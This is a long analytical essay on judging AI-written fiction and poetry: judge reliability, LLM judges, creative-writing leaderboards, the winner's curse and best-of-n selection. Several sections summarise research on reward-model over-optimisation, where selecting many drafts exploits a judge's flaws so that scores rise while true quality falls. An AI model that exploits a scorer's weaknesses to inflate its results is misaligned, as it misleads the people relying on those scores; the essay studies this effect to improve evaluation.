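With creative work, the gain from adding machine scores is likely to be modest. Even a machine that reproduced the consensus score perfectly would correlate at only 0.55 with an editor whose reliability is 0.3, so 100 readings combined with the machine's scores would be about as precise as 143 readings alone.

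The correction fails when the sample doesn't resemble the rest. Suppose half the stories are ghost stories, which the LLM judge overrates by 1 point, and half are love stories, which it overrates by 3. The right correction is 2 points. An editor who reads only ghost stories will find an error of 1, so the corrected average will be 1 point too high. The margin of error will be no larger, because it reflects only variation within the sample. Developers could easily make this mistake by showing experts only the highest-scoring drafts or by reusing last month's corrections for a new model. Developers can sample more ghost stories than love stories, but they then need to weight the results to match the full set.

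Correcting the average score, even perfectly, doesn't help anyone choose a story, because subtracting 1.4 points from all 2,000 scores leaves the stories in the same order.

### Ranking AI systems instead of single works

Comparing two AI systems is easier than choosing between two stories, because each system can write many stories and some of the disagreement about individual stories averages out. This is why the lay readers who read human and AI excerpts gave a precise overall result even though they barely agreed with one another.

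If one system wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p) / n). For a system that wins 55% of the time, this gives:

| Independent judgments | Standard error, in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 37–73% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 45–65% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 50–60% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 52–58% |

Thirty judgments therefore say almost nothing about which system is better, while 1,000 show a small but clear lead.

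However, judgments are rarely independent. If 20 writers each compare the two systems on the same 50 prompts, they make 1,000 judgments, but a writer who dislikes one system's style may vote against it every time. One system may also have had an unusually good idea for a particular prompt, which wins over most of the writers at once. Suppose two judgments correlate at 0.05 when they come from the same writer and at 0.10 when they concern the same prompt. Each judgment shares its writer with 49 others and its prompt with 19, so the variance of the win rate is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

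1 + 49 × 0.05 + 19 × 0.10 = 5.35

The standard error rises from 1.6 points to 3.6, about what 190 independent judgments would give. The 95% range is now 48% to 62%, so the 55% win rate no longer shows which system is better. Giving the same 20 writers more prompts could not bring the standard error below 2.5 points, because their individual tastes would still affect the result. Researchers should treat writers and prompts as samples too when they calculate the margin of error, for example by repeatedly resampling whole writers and whole prompts from the data.

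*On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* (Hass, Rivera and Silvia, 2018) shows how much the number of prompts can matter when ranking people. Three lay raters, paid $16 each, scored the ideas of 80 people. For unusual uses of a brick and a knife, the differences between people that depended on the object were nearly as large as those that held across objects. The table shows the reliability of people's scores, calculated from the paper's variance figures.

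| Raters | Prompts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.79 |

Doubling the number of prompts improved reliability more than any number of extra raters could. The same is probably true of AI systems, since a system that writes good ghost stories may be poor at comedy. A developer who can afford 1,000 expert judgments should usually spread them over hundreds of prompts instead of collecting twenty judgments on each of fifty prompts.

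### Creative-writing leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank AI systems this way, but they use different judges. LMArena asks members of the public to vote between two answers. EQ-Bench's creative-writing leaderboard uses an LLM judge. Hemingway-bench uses professional and other experienced writers, who made more than 5,000 blind comparisons. Surge AI, which runs Hemingway-bench, argues that rival leaderboards reward prose that makes a strong first impression.

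| Leaderboard | Who judges | What more judgments won't fix | Operator's commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | The public | Lay taste and hasty reading | A company that sells evaluations to AI developers |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | An LLM judge | The judge's own biases | Appears small, as an independent developer runs it |
| Hemingway-bench | Writers on Surge AI's platform | Tastes shared by the chosen writers | Surge AI sells human judgments and training data to AI developers |

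LMArena's votes come from so many people and prompts that they are closer to independent than a small panel's. That makes its rankings precise, but they measure what the public likes. Surge AI says users often vote after a few seconds and miss faults, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. With more votes, the rankings would be more precise but would still measure these hasty preferences.

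EQ-Bench has the opposite problem, since a single judge's biases affect every score. When Surge AI examined it, the judge was based on Claude 3.7, so an Anthropic model was grading Anthropic's models and their competitors. In one example, the judge preferred a story crammed with metaphors, while several writers unanimously preferred the plainer one. Surge AI also says that the judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. But "as little as" suggests that this was the worst of several results. With 100 comparisons, a judge that chose at random would score 43% or lower about one time in ten. Surge AI sells human judgment, so it has an obvious reason to publicise the failures of automatic judges.

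Hemingway-bench comes closest to measuring what experts think, but its ranking reflects more than creative writing because the prompts include business documents and emails to landlords. Surge AI chose writers with high scores for writing and evaluating on its platform. If agreeing with other raters helped raise those scores, the panel will agree more than writers in general would. With ten models, the 5,000 comparisons would give each model about 1,000, for a standard error of 1.6 points if the comparisons were independent. The true standard error depends on how many writers and prompts there were.

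A leaderboard scored by an LLM judge could stay cheap and correct its scores by having experts read a random sample of the stories. It would need a separate sample for each AI model, because the LLM judge may overrate some models' styles more than others. If experts read 100 stories from each of 20 models, that makes 2,000 readings, plus another 100 for each new model.

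## How much does picking the best of many drafts gain when judges are unreliable?

A leaderboard can show which AI system writes better on average, but a magazine that needs one poem can ask a system for a hundred drafts and print the best. The drafts cost very little, but reading them is expensive, and an unreliable reader will often fail to pick the best one.

*Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, a study of how groups of people develop ideas, names four things that determine how good a group's best ideas are: the average quality of the ideas, their number, how much they vary in quality, and how well the group can tell good ones from bad. The last three determine how much better a chosen draft is than an average one, and a short formula combines them.

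### The formula

Suppose the drafts' consensus scores follow a bell curve with an average of 5 on a ten-point scale and a standard deviation, s, of 1 point. An editor with perfect judgment who picked the best of ten drafts would get one with a consensus score of 6.54 on average. The gain is 1.54 points because the largest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the curve's average. For n draws, this number of standard deviations is K(n). It has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists its values for up to 200 draws.

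A real editor's scores also contain error. Reliability, r, is the consensus variance, s², divided by the variance of the editor's scores, so those scores have a standard deviation of s / √r. The highest of n scores is therefore K(n) × s / √r above the average score.

Only part of that lead is quality. If r were 0.5, quality and error would vary equally, and a draft that scored 2 points above average would typically owe 1 point to quality and 1 to luck. In general, quality accounts for a share r of the lead, which gives

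expected gain = r × K(n) × s / √r = K(n) × √r × s

Breeders have long used the same equation to predict how much a herd will improve if they breed only from the best animals. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves it for AI agents that choose between computer programs. This version replaces √r with the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, so the formula also works for a machine judge.

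One published poet's scores had a reliability of 0.33 in the SciFaiku study. The table shows how much a poet with that reliability would gain by reading every draft once and picking the favourite.

| Drafts | Gain with perfect judgment | Gain with one poet | Gain that the poet's score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.88 | 2.68 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 1.13 | 3.42 |
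| 50 | 2.25 | 1.29 | 3.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.44 | 4.37 |

Gains are in points, or equivalently in multiples of s. Going from 10 drafts to 100 adds only 0.56 points to the poet's gain. The poet would need to read 164 drafts to gain as much as a perfect judge would from 10.

Extra drafts are a poor substitute for a good judge, especially when the available judge is weak. Lee and colleagues show that a judge's chance of picking the better of two random candidates is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. The poet's chance is 69%. They calculate that a judge who is right 61.5% of the time needs 907 candidates to do as well as one who is right 79.4% of the time does with eight.

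The poet will also usually miss the best draft. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a 50% chance of picking the best of ten drafts requires scores that correlate at about 0.78 with true quality. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching that correlation takes the average score of about four poets. The same chance of picking the best of 100 drafts takes about ten poets. But missing the best of 100 may lose very little quality, because the next few drafts are usually almost as good.

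### The winner's curse

With ten drafts, the poet's favourite gets an average score of 7.7 from the poet but an average consensus score of only 5.9. The poet is as likely to score a draft too low as too high, but a draft scored too high is more likely to win, so the winner is usually worse than its score. This effect, called the winner's curse, grows with the number of drafts. With a hundred drafts, the favourite averages 9.4 from the poet and 6.4 by consensus.

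Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name that *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Their simplest example has three options of equal value. If each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average. The effect shrinks when the options differ in value, because a draft that is far better than its rivals doesn't need luck to win. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54 when the three true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart.

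The inflated score and the wrong choice are separate problems. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) makes this distinction for companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one that does best. In the example with ten drafts, the winner's score is 1.79 points too high, while the loss from not picking the best draft is 0.65 points. Correcting the score doesn't necessarily reduce the loss. In the paper's simulations, uncorrected averages were the best guide to which option to pick, even when they badly overstated how good it was.

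The usual correction is to shrink each score towards the average:

corrected score = average + r × (score − average)

For the winner, this gives 5 + 0.33 × 2.68, or about 5.9, which is right on average. Shrinking can change the order of the drafts only when some have had more readers than others. Suppose one poet gives draft P a 9, while four poets give draft Q an average of 8. The reliability of four poets' average is 0.66. Q is the better choice because its corrected score is 5 + 0.66 × 3 = 7.0, while P's is 5 + 0.33 × 4 = 6.3.

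Shrinking requires a good estimate of r, and the simple version assumes that the bell curve describes the drafts reasonably well. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more elaborate version reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the winner's curse in AI systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of test questions. They checked the final versions on 600 questions not used in the choice. When the systems used 16 questions to choose, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points too high on a 100-point scale. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high. In one experiment where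 the starting instructions already worked well, the apparent gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but real performance fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

These tasks had right answers, and the errors came from using few questions rather than from differences in taste, but the arithmetic is the same. Hu and Tang's general result also covers errors that all the candidates share. If a poet is in a good mood and gives every draft an extra point, the same draft wins, but its score overstates its quality by another point. Shrinking the scores towards that poet's average can't remove the extra point.

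The alternative is to show the winner to people who had no part in choosing it. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, though single estimates were still typically off by about 6 points. But holding back readings for this test leaves fewer for choosing the winner. In Hu and Tang's experiments, systems that used half the questions to choose and half to confirm ended up slightly worse than systems that used all of them to choose, although the difference may have been chance.

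### How to spend 100 readings

A magazine that can afford 100 readings could have one poet read each of 100 drafts, ten poets read each of ten drafts, or something in between. The formula gives the gain for each option if r is set to the reliability of the average score. The table assumes the magazine has corrected for differences in how harshly judges score. Its three columns cover a weak judge, a published poet judging poems, and a published writer judging short stories, whose reliability was 0.55 in the earlier studies.

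| Drafts and readers | Single-judge reliability 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 drafts, one reader each | 0.83 | 1.44 | 1.86 |
| 50 drafts, two readers each | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.89 |
| 25 drafts, four readers each | 1.13 | 1.60 | 1.79 |
| 10 drafts, ten readers each | 1.14 | 1.40 | 1.48 |

For the poets, 25 drafts with four readers each is the best of these options. Going from 100 drafts to 25 lowers K(n) by 22%, but going from one reader to four raises the square root of reliability by 42%, from 0.57 to 0.81. Going from 25 drafts to 10 lowers K(n) by another 22%, while going from four readers to ten raises the square root of reliability by only 12%, because the scores from four readers are already fairly reliable.

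Each draft needs more judges when the judges are less reliable. With weak judges, one reading per draft wastes much of the variety among the drafts, and four to ten readings do much better. Writers judging stories agree well enough that one or two readings are plenty. Numbers of judges close to the best one give similar gains, so a magazine with only a rough idea of its judges' reliability won't lose much by guessing. Two to four judges per draft would be a reasonable default.

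### A quick screen, then a panel

One reading is often enough to show that a draft is unlikely to win, so giving every draft four readers wastes readings. The magazine could instead have one poet read each of 50 drafts, keep the ten with the highest scores, and give each of those to five new poets. This also takes 100 readings.

After the first round, the ten finalists' consensus scores average 0.79 points above the average for all 50 drafts. The panel then picks one of the better finalists, which brings the total gain to about 1.87 points. A single round would need about 230 readings to achieve the same gain. Screening 60 or 70 drafts and giving each finalist fewer readers produces nearly the same result.

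The finalists need fresh judges because a poet who reads a draft twice doesn't give two independent opinions. Suppose one poet screens all 50 drafts, with scores that are 33% shared taste, 37% private taste and 30% random error. The finalists will include drafts that appeal to this poet in particular. Even if the poet reread the drafts so often that no random error remained, the gain would rise only from 1.29 points to 1.54. Five new poets also have private tastes, but their tastes differ and partly cancel out.

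Fresh judges will also give most finalists lower scores than the first reader did. The finalists' first scores average 7.4, but their consensus scores average 5.8. This drop is due to the winner's curse, though an editor who didn't know about it might conclude that the panel was too harsh or that the drafts get worse on a second look. It is still legitimate to count each finalist's first score as a sixth reading, and doing so makes the choice very slightly better.

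The panel's scores are also subject to the winner's curse. The winning draft averages about 7.4 from the five new poets, but its consensus score is about 6.9, because it was chosen for having the highest of ten such averages. To estimate how good its chosen poem is, the magazine needs a third set of readers or has to shrink the score toward the mean.

An LLM judge could screen thousands of drafts in the first round at almost no cost. The panel can then correct the LLM's mistakes among the finalists, but not among the drafts the LLM rejected.

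### Drafts that resemble one another

All these gains are proportional to s, which may be small when one AI model writes every draft from the same prompt. The poets' reliability of 0.33 came from judging poems by 205 different students, and those poems probably varied more than one model's drafts would.

Suppose s is 0.5 points instead of 1, while the poets' errors stay as large as before. The consensus variance falls to a quarter, so single-judge reliability falls from 0.33 to

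(0.33 / 4) / (0.33 / 4 + 0.67) = 0.11

Having one poet pick the best of ten drafts now gains 1.54 × √0.11 × 0.5, or about 0.25 points, compared with 0.88 before. Halving the spread in quality among the drafts removes more than two thirds of the gain, because the best draft is closer to the average and the poet is less likely to identify it.

Adding readers can't make up for a lack of variety among the drafts. If ten poets read every draft, the gain would be 0.57 points. Perfect judgment would raise it to 0.77, which is still less than a single poet gained from the more varied drafts. The magazine might do better to ask for drafts with different subjects, forms or narrators, even if their average quality falls. With one poet choosing from ten drafts, doubling s from 0.5 to 1 would be worthwhile as long as the average fell by less than about 0.63 points.

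Developers can easily overlook this problem because they usually test a machine judge on answers to many different prompts at once. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts, each with four answers by Llama models. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt.

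Landesberg also tested five judges on a smaller set of 500 prompts. The results provide a rough check of the formula, which predicts that a judge will achieve a fraction of a perfect judge's gain equal to the correlation between its scores and quality among the drafts.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
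| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns match closely. In the main test, GPT-5 did a little worse than the formula predicts, getting 21% of the possible gain with a correlation of 0.27. One likely reason is that it gave the same score to two thirds of the pairs of answers it could have separated, and Landesberg broke ties at random. When GPT-5 compared answers directly, ties became rare and it chose much better between two answers, but comparing every pair did not reliably help when there were four answers.

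These were general chatbot answers from several Llama set-ups, so they may have varied more than drafts from a single one, and the reference scores were only a stand-in for quality. In a small trial with several answers from one model, the judge's overall correlation was 0.70, but its picks achieved only 2% of the possible gain. The trial had just 24 prompts, so the 2% figure is very imprecise, but it is a good reason to test a judge on the kind of drafts it will have to choose between.

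### Errors that judges share

The formula's bell curve assumption matters less than two others and is probably good enough for ten drafts. If a model writes exceptionally good drafts more often than a bell curve would predict, reading more drafts will help more than the tables suggest.

One assumption is that the judges' errors are independent. This matters because averaging can't remove errors that the judges share. The next table again divides 100 readings between drafts and judges, with a single-judge reliability of 0.33. In the last column, half of each judge's error variance comes from errors that all the judges make about the same drafts.

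| Drafts and readers | Independent errors | Half the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 drafts, one reader each | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 50 drafts, two readers each | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| 25 drafts, four readers each | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| 10 drafts, ten readers each | 1.40 | 1.06 |

When judges share errors, a panel loses its advantage because a second reader mostly repeats the first one's mistakes. The best use of 100 readings is then to read 100 drafts once each.

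Panels of LLM judges often have this problem, as the six models that rated workplace ideas did. *RoPoLL* (2026) found that correlations between 13 LLM judges averaged 0.49 on two collections of rated answers and 0.71 on a third. It calculated that even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about two independent ones on the first two collections and 1.4 on the third. This estimate may be too low if the judges correlate partly because they recognise the same good answers.

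The other assumption is that the judge doesn't systematically favour anything besides quality. A judge who adds a point to every ornate draft will tend to choose ornate drafts. This bias acts like extra error and reduces the gain if the poets are indifferent to ornament, and it can turn the gain into a loss if they dislike it. Suppose an LLM judge's scores correlate at −0.2 with the poets' consensus. The draft it scores highest out of ten will be, on average, 0.31 points worse than a draft picked at random, and the highest out of a hundred will be 0.50 points worse.

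## What kind of work does best-of-n selection favour?

Best-of-n selection favours whatever the judge scores highest, which includes good writing and anything the judge mistakes for it. If the judge's errors are random, more drafts still help on average. A specific weakness is more dangerous, since more drafts raise the chance that one scores highly because of that weakness.

Suppose an LLM judge is as reliable as one published poet, at 0.33, except that it always ranks poems that end by stating their own moral above all others. One draft in fifty ends this way, and readers rate these drafts a point lower than the rest on average. The table gives the winner's quality, in points above the average draft without a stated moral.

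| Drafts | Chance of at least one moralising draft | Gain without the weakness | Gain with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 40% | 1.13 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 64% | 1.29 | −0.06 |
| 100 | 87% | 1.44 | −0.41 |

This judge does best with about ten drafts. Its choice from 50 drafts is slightly worse than a draft picked at random, even though it scores 98% of drafts as well as a poet would. A developer could easily miss the problem, since a trial with 30 drafts has a 55% chance of containing no moralising poem.

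### When more drafts make things worse

AI researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a set-up that researchers still use. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, used those to pick the best of n answers, and checked the picks against the large model's scores. As n grew, the true score rose and then fell, following

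gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here α is how fast the true score improves at first, and β is how fast the judge's mistakes reduce that improvement. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

The decline is slow because d grows slowly with n. If the gain peaked at 19 drafts, it would take about 8,000 drafts to lose all of it, according to the formula. A rare weakness that always wins, like the love of morals, does harm after far fewer drafts.

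Gao and colleagues also point out that random error can't explain the fall. If a judge's errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality, a higher score always means higher quality on average. So the small reward models must have had errors of another kind.

Judges trained on more human choices can make use of more drafts, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the maximum gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. By that rule, training on 10,000 comparisons instead of 1,000 would raise the maximum gain by only about 15%. Their theory also implies that extra drafts stop helping once drafts greatly outnumber the training comparisons relevant to the prompt. The study again used a reward model in place of people, and its prompts were general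 ones that included code and mathematics.

Even when the average result improves, the number of bad results can rise. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, had a small language model continue film reviews. A program that detects positive sentiment stood in for the human reader, and the continuations it classified as positive counted as acceptable. A reward model trained on simulated choices picked the best of n continuations. As n went from 1 to 32, the average true score improved, but the number of unacceptable continuations that the reward model wrongly passed rose from 104 to 210.

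Both can happen because prompts differ in difficulty. Extra drafts lead to a better winner on an easy prompt, but on a hard one nearly every draft is bad, and a reward model that would reject a single bad draft is likely to overrate at least one of 32.

Rho and Lee reduced the problem by raising the pass mark as n grew, from 0.26 for the best of 4 to 0.75 for the best of 32, on a scale from −1 to 1. They also generated the drafts in two batches of 16, stopping after the first if it produced a clear pass. The number of wrongly accepted continuations fell from 210 to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The same approach would suit a magazine that can leave a page empty. It would set a higher pass mark for the best of 32 submissions than for a single one.

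Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out when a larger n helps and when it harms. They treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With few drafts, the side with the higher average score usually wins. With many, the side whose scores are more spread out wins, because the top scores come from the far end of its range. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises and then falls. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

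n = exp(gap in averages² / (2 × gap in standard deviations²))

Suppose one kind of work scores 1 point lower on average than another, but its scores vary more. If its standard deviation is 0.5 higher, its best draft is expected to overtake the other kind's best at about 7 drafts of each. If its standard deviation is only 0.25 higher, that takes about 3,000. The safe number of drafts is therefore hard to guess without measuring the scores. Yano and colleagues tested the theory on mathematics and coding problems, with 10,000 answers for each combination of problem and model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

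Neither of these last two studies concerns literary quality, since a film review can be positive but badly written, and a poem has no correct answer. The same competition between two kinds of draft might still occur with stories. If an LLM judge gives showy stories both its highest and its lowest marks, a large n would produce showy winners even if plain stories scored higher on average.

### The best of twenty edits

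The best direct test with creative writing is an editing experiment in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* by Chakrabarty and colleagues. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 short drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same two models, trained on experts' edits, then looked for weak phrases in each draft and rewrote them, producing 20 edited versions of every draft. The paper's reward model scored these versions, and the researchers removed any that scored below the original draft.

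Three of nine professional writers ranked three versions of each piece: the first draft, an edit chosen at random from those remaining, and the highest-scoring edit. The last column of the table shows the approximate share of head-to-head comparisons each version won, calculated from the mean ranks.

| Version | Mean rank (1 is best) | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's pick | 1.58 | 71% |
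| Random edit | 2.09 | 46% |
| First draft | 2.26 | 37% |

Choosing among the edits improved the mean rank by 0.51, while the random edit was 0.17 better than the first draft. This may understate the value of choosing, because the random edit had already passed the reward model's first round of selection. The reward model's pick had the best mean rank for both AI models and all three kinds of writing.

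The reward model predicted writers' preferences much better when the gap between scores was large. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions only 55% of the time when their scores were within half a point, but 80% of the time when they were more than 3 points apart. The top few of 20 edits often have similar scores, so the reward model probably helped more by avoiding weak edits than by finding the best one.

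The scoring model probably picked work with fewer clichés, redundant phrases and overwrought images, because writers had removed those faults in its training data. The judges may have been unusually sympathetic to that standard. The researchers recruited them through the mailing lists of leading graduate writing programmes, and students from such programmes had made edits in the training data. Writers with a different background might have liked the picks less.

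All 20 versions were also edits of one draft, so the reward model could favour better phrasing but had little chance to choose a better idea. The passages were short, and the models that wrote them date from 2024. The researchers tried only one value of n, so it's unclear whether the best of 200 edits would be better still or would expose a weakness in the reward model.

### When people choose

People were picking the best AI poems before reward models were used for it. In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020), GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was given the opening two lines of poems by professional poets and wrote several continuations for each. In half of the experiment, the two researchers used the continuation they agreed was best, and in the other half they used a random one. Readers saw ten pairs, each with a human poem and a GPT-2 poem, and chose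 the one they liked more. Other readers, paid for correct answers, guessed which was human.

| | Random GPT-2 poem | Chosen GPT-2 poem |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which readers preferred the human poem, out of 10 | 6.69 | 6.23 |
| Pairs in which readers identified the human poem, out of 10 | 6.55 | 5.37 |

The researchers' selection made GPT-2's poems much harder to recognise as machine-written but only slightly better liked. It cut readers' advantage over guessing by about three quarters and their preference for the human poems by about a quarter. The researchers may mainly have removed nonsensical continuations, which would have given GPT-2 away. They were economists and psychologists, and poets might have chosen differently.

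Newer models can pass as human without anyone picking out their best work, at least with lay readers. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers put a model through a kind of poetry workshop, had it write 30 poems, and showed readers a random sample. Fifty humanities students and graduates labelled 52% of the model's poems as human, compared with 54% of the poems by established poets. The human influence came from the workshop, before the poems were written. The study did not measure how much better the best of the 30 was than a typical one.

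Curation may still make people like the poems more. Marklová and colleagues mention a study in which readers rated AI haiku made with human intervention more beautiful than human haiku or unassisted AI haiku, even though they couldn't tell human and AI haiku apart.

### Twenty drafts, three plots

People and reward models can only choose among the drafts they are given, and drafts from one model tend to resemble one another. In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for stories about being the only person who remembers yesterday. The three stories they print all begin with the narrator waking up to "an eerie silence".

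They measured this sameness with the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different items would have the same variety as a given set. A set of identical stories scores 1. The five ordinary models they tested, all small and open, scored between 2.4 and 3.3. In the two model families they tested at two sizes, the larger model's stories were less varied. Names also recurred, and only 18% of the proper names in Llama's stories for one prompt were distinct.

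Twenty drafts with a Vendi score of 3 can be worth more than three drafts, because the score measures similarity in meaning, and two stories with the same plot can differ greatly in how well they are told. Suppose 20 drafts share three plots about equally. The table shows how many independent drafts they are worth to a judge who always picks the best.

| How much of the variation in quality comes from the plot | Gain from the best of 20 | Worth this many independent drafts |
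|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 20 |
| Half | 1.64 | about 12 |
| All | 0.85 | 3 |

Similarity between drafts matters most when the judge is looking for a good idea, and less when the idea is fixed and only the prose varies. An editor could make better use of their reading time by sorting the drafts by plot and reading the most promising one or two from each group, instead of filling the shortlist with drafts that share the most common plot.

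Sahu and colleagues tried to make the models themselves more varied. Training a raw language model to follow instructions makes its output less varied, so they taught each instruction-following model to write some passages as its raw version would. Vendi scores rose to between 3.3 and 4.7, and the share of distinct names in Llama's stories doubled to 37%. Three students with technical backgrounds compared sets of five stories from the old and new versions of Llama, and judged the new version more creative in 70% of comparisons.

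It is much less clear whether the individual stories were as good. On the 14 prompts that all three students judged, they agreed closely about creativity (kappa 0.72), but their agreement about quality was worse than chance (kappa −0.17). With so few prompts, the negative kappa could easily be a chance result, but it doesn't support any verdict on quality. The researchers dropped the human quality ratings and relied on automatic ones, including scores from the reward model used in the editing experiment. The automatic ratings were mixed. The reward model's score rose from 5.9 to 6.7 for Llama but fell from 7.4 to 6.3 for Qwen3 32B, the largest of the newer models.

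This gap matters for best-of-n selection because variety helps only if some of the added drafts are better. If the new version only writes more kinds of mediocre story, an editor will have more to read without finding a better story to print.

### The best average or the keenest fan

A panel can choose the draft with the highest average score or the draft that one judge loves most, as when an editor argues for a manuscript that colleagues would have turned down. Suppose five editors score three drafts.

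| Draft | Ruth | Omar | Ines | Nora | Paul | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |
| Q | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6.6 | 10 |
| R | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.8 | 8 |

Choosing by average score picks P, which no judge dislikes or loves. Choosing by the highest single score picks Q. Averaging doesn't penalise disagreement itself. If Nora had given Q an 8, it would have averaged 7.2 and won despite Paul's 4. But the scale tilts averaging towards work that nobody dislikes, because when a typical good draft scores 7, an admirer can go at most 3 points higher, while a critic can go 6 points lower.

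Choosing the draft with the highest single score partly rewards luck, because random error can raise a score. Suppose five readers score ten drafts, and their scores are again 33% shared taste, 37% private taste and 30% random error. The table compares the winners under each rule. The last column shows how far above average the winner's keenest reader would rate it if that reader's random error were removed.

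| Rule | Winner's gain by consensus | Keenest reader's lasting view of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 1.30 | 2.5 |
| Highest single score | 1.11 | 2.6 |

Choosing the draft with the highest average rating and choosing the one with the highest single rating give surprisingly similar results. With five readers, the draft with the highest average nearly always has at least one reader who likes it a lot, so choosing by the highest single rating adds only 0.1 points of lasting enthusiasm and loses about 0.2 points for everyone else. But the calculation assumes that all drafts are equally divisive. If a few drafts do split readers into those who love them and those who hate them, choosing by the highest single rating could find work that the average would miss.

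None of the selection experiments compared the two rules. The closest is the editing experiment, in which the reward model agreed more with the majority view of three writers than with individual writers. The model may have learned a middle-of-the-road taste, but a majority view also contains less random error, so any reasonable judge would agree with it more. A direct test would have the same panel choose one draft by each rule, then ask new readers to score the two drafts and say whether they would want to read more by the same author. Draft Q might score lower but leave more readers wanting to read on.

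### Why n and the selector should be published

In published comparisons, as in prizes, selection alone can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose a model's poems are as good on average as those of a group of human poets, and vary as much in quality. One poet picks their favourite of 25 AI poems, and other poets compare it with a human poem chosen at random. If the reliability of a single judge is 0.33, the other poets would prefer the AI poem about 68% of the time. Somebody who read only that figure would conclude that the model writes better than the poets, although the preference comes entirely from selecting one poem out of 25.

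The bias can also favour human writers, for example when a model's first attempt is compared with published poems by someone like Maya Angelou, which the poet has revised and an editor has selected. Neither comparison is wrong, but a random draft shows what the model typically writes, while a chosen one shows what a person can get from it by reading a given number of drafts.

Anyone publishing a comparison should therefore report how many drafts each side produced, how many were discarded before scoring, and who or what chose the rest. According to *GPT Poetry*, one well-known experiment used the first five poems that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in each poet's style, so readers know that nobody picked the best. Because of the winner's curse, researchers should also report whether the same judge chose the drafts and scored the final comparison.

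## Where does human judgment become the bottleneck?

The people who choose among AI drafts may lack the time to read them all, the skill to recognize good work, or the judgment to tell which of two excellent pieces is better. Some verdicts also take years to reach, and others matter only because people give them.

### The hours it takes to read

At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word story takes 20 minutes to read and an 80,000-word novel takes 5 hours and 20 minutes. If three people each read 100 drafts, they need a combined 100 hours for stories and 1,600 hours for novels.

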